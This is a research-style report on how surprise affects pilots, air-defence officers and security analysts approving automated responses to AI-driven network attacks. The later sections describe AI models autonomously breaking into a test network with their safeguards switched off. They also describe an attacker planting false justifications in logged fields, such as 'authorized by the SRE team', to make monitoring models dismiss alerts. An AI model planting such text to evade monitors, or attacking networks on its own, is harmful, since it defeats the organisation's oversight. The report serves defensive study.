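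There is much less evidence that any gain lasts. The trials of varied practice, COOL, ABC and the two stall methods tested pilots in the same session as the training. NLR asked pilots about their experiences after two months but did not test them again. Even within NLR's training session, fewer pilots leaned back and breathed deeply in the last emergency than in the previous one. A useful next trial would bring pilots back after six months for an emergency they had neither practised nor heard about.

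### Clearer messages and angle-of-attack displays

A change to the cockpit can help pilots who have forgotten their training, as long as they notice and understand it. The simplest change would be a message that names the failure and the first action to take. The French appeal court concluded that such a message might have helped the crew of flight 447. It might also have helped the other crews who lost their airspeed readings and did not apply the procedure.

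But this is an inference from accidents and incidents. The warning tone in Beringer and Harris's experiment did not visibly help pilots, though a tone gives them less information than a message. Researchers could test the idea directly by exposing crews to an unannounced loss of airspeed, giving half the crews the message, and measuring what each crew did first and whether it found the procedure.

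An angle-of-attack display shows pilots how close the wing is to a stall. The pilots of flight 447 did not have such a display, which could have contradicted the idea that the aircraft was flying too fast. After the accident, the BEA recommended that European and American regulators consider requiring an angle-of-attack indicator.

People can still misread a correct display. Landman and colleagues tested this with non-pilots, using the artificial horizon, which shows whether an aircraft is banked. In a simulator, participants turned the control the wrong way in 9.8 per cent of runs when the display matched what they expected, and in 75 per cent when it showed a bank in the opposite direction. Misleading sensations during real flight also increased such errors, from 23 to about 60 per cent.

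The experiments show that a person can act on an expectation while looking at an instrument that contradicts it. They did not involve an angle-of-attack display, however, and trained pilots would probably make fewer of these mistakes. An angle-of-attack indicator would also need a way to handle faulty sensor data, since the angle-of-attack reading on the Boeing 737 MAX flights was false.

### Replacing lost airspeed

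Computers can estimate airspeed without pitot probes because the wing's lift depends on speed and angle of attack. In simplified form:

v = √(2nW / (ρSC))

where W is the aircraft's weight, n is the load on it as a multiple of normal gravity, ρ is the density of the air, S is the wing area and C is the lift coefficient, which the computer works out mainly from the angle of attack. The Boeing 787 can display a backup speed of this kind. An older Airbus system shows a coloured scale based on angle of attack instead, but Airbus intended it for use below about 25,000 feet, well below the altitude at which flight 447 lost its airspeed.

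A replacement speed could prevent some surprises if the computers accepted it as reliable enough to keep the autopilot connected. Preventing a surprise is a stronger remedy than helping a pilot who is already confused. On flight 447, a replacement speed would have been most useful in the first minute, before the correct speeds returned.

The calculation also depends on a working angle-of-attack sensor. If that sensor fails, the backup speed may be wrong too, so the computers need another way to check it. Using different sensors should make the system safer, but that expectation is not based on measurements of how crews respond when the backup appears.

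### Assistants that detect startle

The European research project HAIKU has developed a prototype AI assistant designed to recognise when a pilot is startled and guide the crew through the next steps. In principle, such an assistant could avoid the startle paradox, because the pilot would not have to notice the startle or remember to begin a checklist.

To do this, the assistant has to detect startle reliably. So far, Sharma and colleagues have tested their models only on a few recordings from people with no flying experience.

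False alarms could be a serious problem because startle is rare. If a detector correctly identified 90 per cent of startled minutes and 90 per cent of normal ones, and a pilot was startled in one minute out of 10,000, only about one alert in 1,100 would be correct. Designers could greatly reduce this problem by activating the detector only after a failure or cockpit warning, when startle is much more likely.

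The assistant would then have to give useful guidance at the right time. The COOL trial suggests that advice to breathe and observe could do harm while the aircraft is still pitching up. A prompt to lower the nose might be better, but only if the assistant had identified the stall correctly. To show that the assistant helps, researchers would have to compare crews with and without it and score their first actions and later decisions. They should include failures in which the assistant receives false data, because on flight 447 the flight director probably encouraged the pilot to keep the nose up.

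## Air-defence decisions made under sudden warning

A pilot who gets an unexpected warning has to control an aircraft, while an air-defence officer has to decide whether a weapon should respond to a threat reported by a machine. The officer's role is closer to that of an approver, a person who must consent before an automated defence acts. The officer can mistakenly fire at something harmless or hold fire during a real attack. Waiting a little longer may bring information that prevents either mistake, but it doesn't help a pilot in a stall.

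Military inquiries examined in detail the decisions that led the American cruiser USS Vincennes to shoot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and a Patriot missile battery to shoot down a British Tornado jet in 2003. The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov dismissed a false missile alert in 1983, but the main source for that case is Petrov himself.

### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport. About seven minutes later, two missiles from the ship hit the Airbus, killing all 290 people on board. For the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Rear Admiral William Fogarty compared the crew's testimony with data tapes from the ship's Aegis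 combat system. The testimony conflicted with the tapes on most of what had made the aircraft look dangerous.

| | Ship's data tapes | Crew's reports |
|---|---|---|
| Identification code | Civilian code throughout | A military code that Iranian F-14 fighters used |
| Altitude | Climbing steadily, to 13,500 feet when the first missile hit | Descending, at about 7,800 feet |
| Speed near the end | About 385 knots | 445 knots |
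| Course | Inside its 20-mile-wide airway | Veering into an attack position |

Aircraft answer radio queries with a code, in a system called identification friend or foe (IFF). The operator who queried the airliner left his equipment set to the range of Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds after the plane took off. He saw a military code only briefly, but he announced a possible F-14, and the airliner kept that label. The code may have come from an aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because atmospheric conditions carried signals unusually far that day.

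The crew had good reasons to expect an F-14. Iran had just moved some to Bandar Abbas, and intelligence reports warned of an attack around the 4 July holiday. A year earlier, an Iraqi aircraft had hit the USS Stark by mistake, killing 37 of its crew. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the region had challenged aircraft by radio 150 times. Of those challenges, 125 were to Iranian military aircraft and only two were to airliners, although more than 1,000 commercial flights crossed the Gulf each week.

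The captain, Will Rogers, learned of the possible threat about three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire. He was mostly occupied with the gunboats. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and the ship turned so sharply to aim the other that books and loose equipment fell off the desks. Rogers had told his commander that he would fire at 20 nautical miles unless the aircraft turned away, but he held off when it reached that distance. When the aircraft was somewhere between 15 and 12 miles away, a petty officer began to report that it was descending. Rogers decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first report.

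According to Fogarty's report, the petty officer kept calling out a falling altitude while his console showed a rising one. A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, whom Fogarty called in to explain the discrepancies, suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which someone already convinced of an explanation unconsciously makes the evidence fit it. In Landman's model, surprise prompts a person to reframe. On this reading, the problem on the Vincennes was that the rising altitude did not surprise the people who should have noticed it.

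Fogarty also considered whether the petty officer had confused the altitude reading with the range, which really was falling, or had called out ranges that others took for altitudes. Neither mistake would require psychological distortion, though the belief that the aircraft was an F-14 would help explain why nobody questioned him.

The crew's memories of what they saw are unreliable. Several recalled an altitude of about 7,800 feet before or during the engagement. Fogarty traced one such recollection to the airliner's altitude 33 seconds after the first missile hit, as the wreckage fell towards the sea. More than nine hours after the shootdown, the ship's written report still described the aircraft as having been descending at 7,800 feet. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, at first wrongly told the public that the airliner had been diving outside its air corridor,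 according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

### The checks available on the Vincennes

The simplest check was to read the altitude. Rogers's chief adviser on air threats had the altitude on his own console but relied on the shouted reports. The large displays Rogers was watching could not show it. Another officer jumped up and suggested that the aircraft might be an airliner. Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge this, but the suggestion changed nothing.

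The crew also warned the aircraft repeatedly by radio and took its silence as a bad sign. But the silence was weak evidence of an attack, because the warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were meant for, and Fogarty thought the airliner's pilots were probably too busy with the climb to monitor the civilian distress frequency.

The closest comparison is the frigate USS Sides, which was about 18 miles away and tracking the same aircraft. Some of its crew read a civilian code and took the aircraft for a regular airline flight. Its captain judged the aircraft no threat, partly because its course would not bring it close to his ship and he detected no fighter radar. Someone with similar data could therefore reach the right answer. But the Sides was not in the gunfight and the aircraft was not heading for it, so the comparison cannot show whether expectation, stress or real danger explains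 the different judgments.

The senior officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Crowe thought none was critical, because an unidentified aircraft was approaching the ship without answering, so Rogers would have had to treat it as hostile anyway. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. Crist's view fits the sequence of events somewhat better, since Rogers had already held fire once and the descent was the most important new information after that. But he was also running out of distance in which to act, and we cannot tell from the tapes which weighed more with him.

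The inquiry's reconstruction of the data deserves more trust than its judgements of blame. The US military was investigating itself and did not have the airliner's flight recorders, which Iran was best placed to provide. ADST's *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014) places the cruiser in Iranian territorial waters at the time, but the ship's radio warnings referred to international waters.

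Explanations that don't rely on expectation usually cite stress, but the organisation of the crew also mattered. A 1992 thesis, whose abstract appears in The Black Vault's *Shootdown Iran Air Flight 655*, explains the shootdown by organisational and contextual factors, as an alternative to studies centred on stress. Fogarty's findings give this approach some support. Rogers had moved his most trusted air-defence officer into a wider role, and an inexperienced officer had taken over the old one. The petty officer thought the replacement was weak and began to lead the team himself, which removed one possible check on his reports.

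Fogarty recommended that the Navy study how stress affects crews in modern warships, and Crist wanted battle simulations to measure the effects of overload on participants. The Navy later set up a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that the government also promised to modify the ships' displays and give Aegis operators psychological tests. The tests would help only if the problem was that some operators were unsuited to the job. An experimenter could separate the effects of stress and expectation by showing several crews the same climbing airliner, giving some of them a gunfight to manage and some an intelligence warning about F-14s.

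### The Patriot battery and the Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, an American Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their radar showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions, heading straight at them. They queried it by IFF (identification friend or foe) and got no reply.

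The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. *Lessons Learned Blue Blue Air Defence Capabilities*, an article on the Australian Army website The Cove, gives three minutes from when the aircraft was classified as a missile to when it was destroyed. The figures need not conflict, since the longer one includes the Patriot missile's flight and perhaps some time before the crew began to decide.

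The alert may well have surprised the crew, because they were looking for a different kind of weapon, but the British inquiry does not list surprise among its eight contributory factors. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, so a calm crew with the same training and screen would probably have fired too. However, the inquiry's public summary gives almost no account of the crew's state of mind, so surprise could still have made them less inclined to question the symbol.

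The symbol was wrong because the Patriot's computer used very broad criteria, meant to cover anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The Tornado met these criteria as it began its descent. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. It also faulted the crew's training for concentrating on generic threats rather than on threats specific to Iraq or on recognising false alarms.

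The battery's crew sent an IFF query, but two problems made this check less reliable. The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display, and the battery had not loaded the codes for a second IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. With a fuller picture of the airspace, they would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

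The inquiry found that if the air-defence crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed, so waiting would probably have saved the aircraft. But if the aircraft had been a real missile, the same delay could have killed the air-defence crew.

The American investigation concluded that the crew followed their procedures and fired in "perceived self-defense", according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Caplin (2004), then a British defence minister, told Parliament that the shootdown had no single cause. On 2 April 2003, less than two weeks after the Tornado was shot down, Patriots also shot down a US Navy F-18 and killed its pilot, according to UPI's *UK Faults Self And US For Plane Shootdown* (2004). A second mistake so soon suggests that the system and its procedures were more of a problem than one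 crew's nervousness.

### Stanislav Petrov's false alarm

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of a Soviet early-warning bunker when its computers reported an American missile launch. In an interview for the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), he described a siren, a red screen with the word "launch", and an alert that the system rated "highest" for reliability. The system then reported four more launches.

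The satellites behind the alert were meant to give Soviet leaders perhaps 30 minutes to respond, twice as long as ground radar allowed, according to Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*. Petrov's centre had to decide whether such alerts were valid. Petrov told the BBC that no rule limited how long he could think, but that every second he took left the leadership with less time. He decided after about five minutes, according to GBH's *The Unsung Soviet Officer Who Averted Nuclear War* (2017), and reported a malfunction.

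Petrov was probably surprised, and the siren may have startled him. It is less clear how strongly he reacted, because his accounts differ. He told the BBC that he sat staring at the screen for a few seconds, unable to move. In an interview quoted in Daily Kos' *World War III almost happened on this day 30 years ago* (2013), he said that he and his colleagues were in shock for 15 seconds. In a 2016 interview reported by GBH, he insisted that his crew were jolted but did not panic. Even 15 seconds is short compared with the five minutes he spent on the decision.

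Like the crew of the Vincennes, Petrov was working at a time when his side feared an attack. But he expected the United States to start a nuclear war with a massive strike, and five missiles did not fit that expectation. The alert also seemed suspiciously clear to him, since it had passed 28 or 29 levels of checks. He had some reason to doubt the equipment too. Podvig's *Russian Early-Warning System* describes spacecraft malfunctions and software problems in the satellite programme both before and after it entered full service in 1982.

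Accounts conflict over what Petrov could check. He told the BBC that a separate group of operators had detected no missiles. GBH, however, reports that data from additional satellites seemed to confirm the strike, which is hard to reconcile with the account by Forden and colleagues, in which the satellites took turns and only one was watching. If the separate group was using ground radar, the lack of detections was little evidence against an attack. Radar could detect missiles only in about the last 15 minutes of their flight, so after five minutes it would have shown nothing even in a real attack.

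Sunlight most likely caused the alarm. Forden and colleagues calculated that the satellite, the main American missile field and the sun were in line when it sounded, so high clouds could have reflected light into the satellite's sensors. A second satellite at a different angle would not have detected the same reflections. The Soviet Union apparently assigned a satellite to provide this second view the following year.

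Petrov had less power over the outcome than people commonly believe. Podvig says in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025) that alerts moved up the chain of command automatically and that Petrov could neither order a launch nor stop one. Soviet leaders would have fired only after evidence of nuclear explosions on their own territory. Petrov was therefore closer to an adviser than an approver, though a confident report from him that the attack was real would still have been dangerous.

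### Surprise and false expectation

In the stall experiment by Landman and colleagues, pilots made fewer mistakes when they knew what was coming. The Vincennes crew also had advance notice, from intelligence about F-14s and a possible holiday attack, but it contributed to their mistake. Advance notice helps when the expected event happens, but it can lead people to misinterpret a different event.

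Expecting an attack is not an error in itself. A rule from probability theory shows where the expectation belongs:

odds of an attack after an alert = odds before it × (chance of such an alert in an attack ÷ chance of such an alert without one)

The first term is for what the officer already knows about the danger, and the second is for the evidence. Suppose that Petrov had thought an attack and a fault equally likely when the siren sounded, and that a fault was ten times as likely as an attack to produce a report of only five missiles. The odds of an attack would then have been one to ten, a probability of about 9 per cent. He later put the odds at 50-50, so he must have thought an attack more likely at the outset than this example assumes, or trusted his argument about the five missiles less.

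The Vincennes crew's expectation of an attack rightly raised the first term. If the medical team was correct, that expectation also changed what the petty officer thought his console showed, so the crew counted it twice. In the Patriot case, the error was in the second term, because the missing codes and the faulty transponder made a friendly aircraft much more likely to be silent than the crew could have known.

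Independent evidence can correct both kinds of error. In November 1979, someone mistakenly loaded a training tape into an American warning computer, which then showed a massive Soviet attack. Forden and colleagues report that leaders discovered the mistake when they checked the raw satellite data and found no launches. On the Vincennes, by contrast, reports that seemed to confirm one another may all have come from the same few people on the same voice circuit.

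### What three famous cases can support

These cases are good evidence that a trained crew can act as though an aircraft is descending while their own instruments show it climbing, and that officers can follow their procedures correctly and still shoot down a friendly aircraft. Like accident files, they cannot show how often surprise or false expectation leads to a wrong decision. Two became well known because the officers fired at the wrong target, and the third because an officer doubted an alert that turned out to be false.

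Petrov's restraint is particularly easy to overrate, because doubting an alert is a good policy only if false alerts are common enough, or waiting is safe enough, to justify it. Several airline crews who lost their airspeed readings in cruise disbelieved a stall warning and landed safely, but on flight 447 the second stall warning was correct. The crew of the Stark did not fire at the aircraft that attacked them.

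The quality of the evidence also varies widely. The Vincennes tapes record what the system showed second by second, whereas the public account of the Patriot shootdown is a six-page summary. The only evidence of Petrov's reasoning comes from interviews, many given decades later to people who already knew he had been right.

Podvig says that false alarms were relatively common in the Soviet system and that officers had established procedures for checking them. Records showing how long each officer took to check those ordinary alarms, and what they consulted, would be better evidence about surprise than another account of the famous 1983 false alarm.

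## Approving a defence against an unexpected AI attack

A security analyst can face a decision much like an air-defence officer's. When an automated defence detects signs that an AI system is attacking the organisation's network, the analyst must decide whether to let the defence isolate part of the network, revoke someone's credentials or shut down a service.

Some security teams already work roughly this way. *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) describes CyberAlly, an AI assistant that sorted alerts and proposed responses. A person still had to approve actions such as restarting a service, and analysts reversed some of the assistant's unintended blocks.

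Approving a defence when there is no attack interrupts the organisation's own work, and refusing one during a real attack leaves the attacker free to continue. Surprise could slow the decision, or leave the approver with a wrong idea of the attack long after the first alert. In the essay *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), MalwareTech, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry worm in 2017, describes a lasting misunderstanding. A security team wipes the computer that set off the alert, without realising that the attacker has already used stolen passwords to move to another one.

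### How far AI attackers can go alone, and how fast

The strongest public evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), AISI reports that it gave three OpenAI models a simulated company network to break into without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Unlike earlier test networks, this one had no weak route planted by AISI for the models to find, and its design had been through a security review, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

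The models had some advantages that a real attacker might lack. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes three of them:

- AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse or limit help with hacking.
- The network had automated security controls, but no security team was watching or responding.
- A setup mistake gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI intended, though no login credentials.

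The network was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so there was less to search but also fewer ways in.

Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. Its median was 15.4 hours, and GPT-6 Astra's was 42.6 hours. A two-minute approval would take up less than 1 per cent of even the fastest run. However, these totals do not show how much time an approver would have, because the test did not measure when a security team would have noticed the models, and in a real attack most of the damage may come in the last few minutes.

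The results are better evidence of autonomy than of speed. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a high-level goal. AISI thinks its results support OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models Critical. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost about $168, so an attacker with a model this capable could afford to keep trying.

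Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks on real organisations since September 2026, according to Martin's news report *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (2026). Attackers are using software that its developers meant for security testing. The NCSC says that AI makes attackers faster, cheaper and more persistent, but that none of the weaknesses they exploit is new.

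MalwareTech cites the security firm CrowdStrike's finding that criminal attackers in 2025 took 29 minutes on average to get from the first computer they controlled to a second one, or to more powerful access. The fastest took 27 seconds. MalwareTech believes people still do most of this stage by hand, so the figures are only a rough guide to AI attackers.

MalwareTech also doubts that AI explains why attackers are getting faster, because this interval was already shrinking before AI tools became widely available. That objection seems fair. The essay's evidence about what AI attackers can do is weaker, because it relies on an April AISI test that the December results have superseded. In that test, Claude Mythos Preview took over a weakly defended network in only 3 of 10 attempts.

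How long an approver has depends heavily on the kind of attack. *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (2026) describes an attack whose core took 60 seconds, and notes that ransomware may encrypt a victim's files in under five minutes while other attackers spread through a network over days. It also notes that human decisions and approvals typically take up most of the response time. Surprise probably accounts for only a small part of that time. MalwareTech points out that in many organisations the security team has to persuade other departments before anyone can act, and the whole process can take days.

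### Experiments on approvers

No experiment published since 2025 seems to have tested how human approvers respond to an unexpected AI attack. The two closest studies are simulations without human participants. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) compares human review with automatic containment, but assumes how long reviewers take instead of measuring it. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tests AI systems that contain attacks themselves.

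Studies of stress during cyber-defence exercises could fill part of this gap if they recorded what defenders decided just after an unexpected alert and compared it with what they decided when they knew an alert was coming. Strain that builds up over a long exercise may come from tiredness or workload, and it may not resemble the effect of one unexpected alert. A higher heart rate would not distinguish between the two, as the experiments with pilots showed.

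Researchers could adapt the stall experiment by Landman and colleagues to study how analysts approve defences. Working analysts would receive requests to isolate a server, some during an announced test and others during what they believed was routine work. Half of the requests would be false, so that an analyst who approved everything would not get a perfect score. The researchers would record when each analyst opened the request, named a cause and made a decision. They would then supply evidence against that decision and see whether the analyst changed it.

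Such an experiment should also include a condition in which the analyst expects the request but is busy with something else when it arrives. The stall experiment lacked this condition, which is needed to separate the effect of surprise from that of distraction.

### What carries over from the cockpit

Approvers differ from pilots in ways that affect how much the pilot evidence can tell us.

| Feature | Pilot | Approver | Effect on the comparison |
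|---|---|---|---|
| Bodily threat | Own life at risk | Usually none, though a failed hospital or power system could harm others | Weakens it |
| Manual control | Has to fly while working out the problem | Reads evidence and chooses an action | Weakens it |
| Sudden sound | Alarms and a shaking control column | Often only a message on a screen | Weakens it for startle, much less for surprise |
| Feedback | The aircraft moves at once, but instruments may mislead | May not learn for hours whether the action worked | Strengthens it for lasting misunderstanding |
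| Time available | Seconds or minutes | Seconds to days | Weakens it in slow attacks |
| Reversibility | Lost height limits the chance of recovery | Can undo an isolation, but not a theft of data | Depends on the action |
| Teamwork | One colleague in the same cockpit | Often more colleagues, but perhaps asleep or elsewhere | Could go either way |
| Opponent | None | Can choose the moment and plant false evidence | Strengthens it |

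In the stall experiment, surprised pilots made more errors without reporting much more anxiety. If a wrong frame causes such errors, an approver in no physical danger could make them too. A message on a screen may not startle an approver at all, so the laboratory findings on loud noises probably apply only to security centres with audible alarms.

A more serious difference is that the pilots had to control the aircraft by hand. Some of the surprised pilots' errors probably came from an urge to level a dropping wing, and an approver has no equivalent urge. The approver's task is closer to diagnosing a subtle autopilot fault, or to judging whether a radar contact or missile warning is a real attack, as the officers on the Vincennes and Stanislav Petrov had to do.

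Poor feedback could make an approver's misunderstanding last longer than a pilot's. If the approver isolates one server and the alerts stop, the attack may be over, or the attacker may have moved to a machine that nobody monitors. When the stall warning stopped on flight 447, the pilots still had an altimeter showing that the aircraft was descending, but an approver may have no comparable instrument.

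The pilots in these studies did not face an opponent. A pitot probe can ice over whether or not the captain is in the cockpit, but an attacker can wait for a holiday or start during another emergency. An attacker can also write some of the evidence. Canale tested this with language models that decided whether an alert deserved a human's attention. A simulated attacker put excuses into fields it controlled, such as the name of its own program, and tried again whenever the model rejected one. A typical excuse was that a debugging tool was "authorized by the SRE team for a production hotfix" (SRE teams keep an organisation's online services running).

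Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, a small model, had already dismissed 19 of the 46 attacks that the attacker could try to disguise. With the excuses, it dismissed 22 per cent of the others at the first attempt and 56 per cent within eight. Gemini 4 dismissed fewer, at 17 per cent after one attempt and no more within four. These results come from language models, and a person could phone the team to ask whether the repair was real. But a surprised approver looking for an explanation may accept the first plausible one.

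### An illustration with numbers

This example uses invented times to show which effect of surprise would matter most. An approver takes two minutes to consent to a justified request.

| Stage | What the approver does | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Sees the request and opens it | 30 s |
| Diagnosing | Reads the evidence and judges whether the attack is real | 60 s |
| Deciding | Weighs the interruption against the damage | 20 s |
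| Acting | Chooses what to isolate and confirms | 10 s |

Suppose that attackers take 29 minutes on average to spread from the first computer, and that they are equally likely to do so in any minute, however long they have been there. The chance that an attacker has spread by time t is then

P = 1 − e^(−t/29)

with t in minutes. After two minutes, P is 6.7 per cent. If surprise adds two seconds, about as much as it added to the pilots' first response, P rises to 6.8 per cent.

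A wrong first action costs much more. Suppose the approver isolates the wrong machine, and it takes another 15 minutes to discover the mistake and isolate the right one. P is then 44 per cent. In the stall experiment, 16 of 20 pilots began correctly when they had notice and 6 of 20 when surprised. If approvers did the same, the overall chance that the attacker spreads would be

- with notice: 0.8 × 6.7% + 0.2 × 44% = 14%
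- when surprised: 0.3 × 6.7% + 0.7 × 44% = 33%

The fall in correct first actions therefore adds about 19 percentage points, while the two seconds add 0.1.

Approvers would not necessarily show exactly this fall, since some of the pilots' errors were specific to flying. But a fall half as large, to 11 in 20, would still raise the chance to 24 per cent. The conclusion depends more on the 15 minutes, because a wrong first action would do little harm if the approver's colleagues noticed it within seconds.

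Two seconds may also be the wrong estimate of the delay, because it comes from a stall that was easy to diagnose. The first of the two Lion Air crews took three minutes and 40 seconds to understand their trim problem. If surprise added that much to the diagnosing stage, even an approver who then acted correctly would face a chance of 18 per cent instead of 6.7 per cent.

Every request in this example is real, so an approver who consented without reading would do well. If some requests were false, some of the time spent on diagnosis would be worth the extra risk.

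### Rehearsal, clearer requests and a second person

An organisation could give approvers a short routine to practise until it becomes automatic. Its first step should probably be specific to the task, since the more general COOL checklist worsened pilots' first actions. An approver might first check which machine the request is about, what depends on it, and whether isolating it can wait. Nobody seems to have tested such a routine.

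Practice should also vary, as it did in the successful trial with engine and rudder failures. Approvers could practise with real attacks, false alarms and planted evidence in an unpredictable order. MalwareTech recommends exercises in which testers start with control of an employee's computer and try to reach what criminals want, such as valuable data. These exercises would also suit approvers, as long as someone actually has to authorise the isolation.

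Approvers are easier to surprise in a drill than pilots, because a practice request can reach them at their usual desk on a normal day, whereas a pilot in a simulator expects trouble. However, an approver who receives many practice requests might mistake a real one for another drill. Organisations could reduce this risk by requiring the same response to both and revealing only afterwards that a request was practice.

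A warning that plainly states the cause, which the crew of flight 447 did not get, could shorten the diagnosing stage. If the warning is "Anomalous credential activity, severity 9", the approver still has to work out what happened. It would be more useful to write that an unknown program copied passwords from a particular server two minutes ago, that isolating the server would stop payroll, and that the defence has not found the program elsewhere.

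But a clear message can also be wrong. The Patriot crew saw an unambiguous missile symbol, but the object was a Tornado jet. The request should therefore separate what sensors recorded from what the defence inferred, and mark any text the attacker could have written. It would also help to name one observation that would count against an attack, such as a scheduled repair, and say where the approver can check it. This gives the approver a reason to question the message's interpretation.

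A second person can catch errors, but the effect depends on the rule for combining the two decisions. Suppose two people each judge 80 per cent of requests correctly, and their mistakes are independent. The chances of an error are as follows.

| Rule | Both wrongly let a false request through | A real request fails |
|---|---|---|
| One approver | 20% | 20% |
| Both have to consent | 4% | 36% |
| Either can consent | 36% | 4% |

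In the first row, only one person can make the mistake, and in the last row, one mistaken consent is enough. An organisation may want both people to consent to shutting down a hospital's records system, but it would be safer to let either of them approve isolating a laptop.

Keeping two approvers independent is hard, as the shared voice reports on the Vincennes showed. If the second approver only reads the first one's summary, both will tend to make the same mistakes, and the second check will mostly add delay. The second approver should look at the original data, and preferably form an opinion before hearing the first approver's.

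Preventing the emergency would be better than any of these remedies. MalwareTech points to Windows features that keep stored passwords out of an attacker's reach and give each computer a different administrator password. Together, these make it harder for an attacker who controls one computer to reach the next, which gives the approver longer to decide.

### Approving reversible actions in advance

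An organisation can also take the surprised approver out of the most urgent decisions. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes an "action envelope", a set of actions that an accountable person authorises before any attack. The automated defence may take these actions immediately, and people review them afterwards. Every action in the envelope must be reversible within a time the organisation can tolerate. Any other action needs approval at the time, and if it cannot wait for approval, the defence may not take it.

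Approving the defence in advance lets the approver decide calmly, after consulting the people who run each service. It also leaves time to resolve disagreements, which is hard to do in two minutes. MalwareTech similarly argues that when an alert is of a kind that is rarely false, such as one for a program copying stored passwords, the defence should isolate the computer and lock the account at once, because an organisation can reconnect a computer later but cannot undo a ransomware attack.

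A simple rule shows when advance approval is worthwhile. The defence should act without waiting if

p × L > (1 − p) × C

where p is the probability that the attack is real, L is the extra damage the attacker would do while the approver decided, and C is the cost of a mistaken isolation until someone reverses it. If L is 1,000 times C, as it might be for one employee's laptop, acting at once makes sense even when p is only about 0.1 per cent. If L and C are equal, the attack has to be more likely than not. This rule assumes that the approver would eventually decide correctly. If surprise makes that less likely, the case for advance approval becomes stronger.

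Canale's simulation gives a rough comparison of human review and automatic containment. When people reviewed every alert, they contained 32 attacks in a median of 28.7 minutes. Automatic containment had a median of 8.9 minutes but contained only 17 attacks, and about 2 of its 16 actions a day hit harmless activity that resembled an attack. The medians cover different sets of attacks, so the gap between them may overstate how much time automation would save on any one attack. Canale also assumed the human times, which include no effect of surprise. Still, the results favour automatic action for the clearest cases and human review for the rest.

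### The case against advance approval

False alarms are the most common objection. Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, argues in *One does not simply defend agentically* that defenders cannot use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker whose action fails can try again, but a defender acts on live systems and may cause the outage the attacker wanted. Chismon therefore wants a human to weigh each action and answer for it, according to Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026). The NCSC suggests judging the risk of automation by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Chismon thinks making autonomous defensive actions safe enough is still an unsolved problem.

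Barnes's experiment supports this caution. Four AI models each handled 40 simulated incidents, with tools to isolate computers, block web domains and reset accounts. They identified the real threat whenever they acted, but took at least one wrong containment action in 45 to 82.5 per cent of incidents. GPT-5.2 acted earliest, at about the fourth of 15 steps, and made such mistakes most often. Claude Sonnet 4.5 waited until about the eleventh step and made them least often.

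Much of Sonnet 4.5's advantage came from not acting at all, so its results are weak evidence that waiting makes a defender more accurate. It took containment actions in only 62.5 per cent of incidents. It made a wrong move in 72 per cent of those, compared with 82.5 per cent for GPT-5.2. All four models date from early 2026 or before, so newer ones may well be more careful. Barnes also had no human group for comparison, and surprised people might have done no better.

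False alarms would also make up a larger share of alerts in a real organisation than in these simulations. Canale's recommended system found 61 per cent of attacks and produced 5.8 false alarms a day, but the simulator ran 209 attacks in three two-day runs. If an organisation faced one attack a month, the same system would produce about 285 false alarms for every attack it found. An automatic defence should use a much stricter threshold, as both Canale and MalwareTech recommend in different forms. But a stricter threshold misses more attacks, including some of the unfamiliar ones that an AI attacker might invent. Canale's system found only 17 per cent of attacks of types that weren't used to tune its rules.

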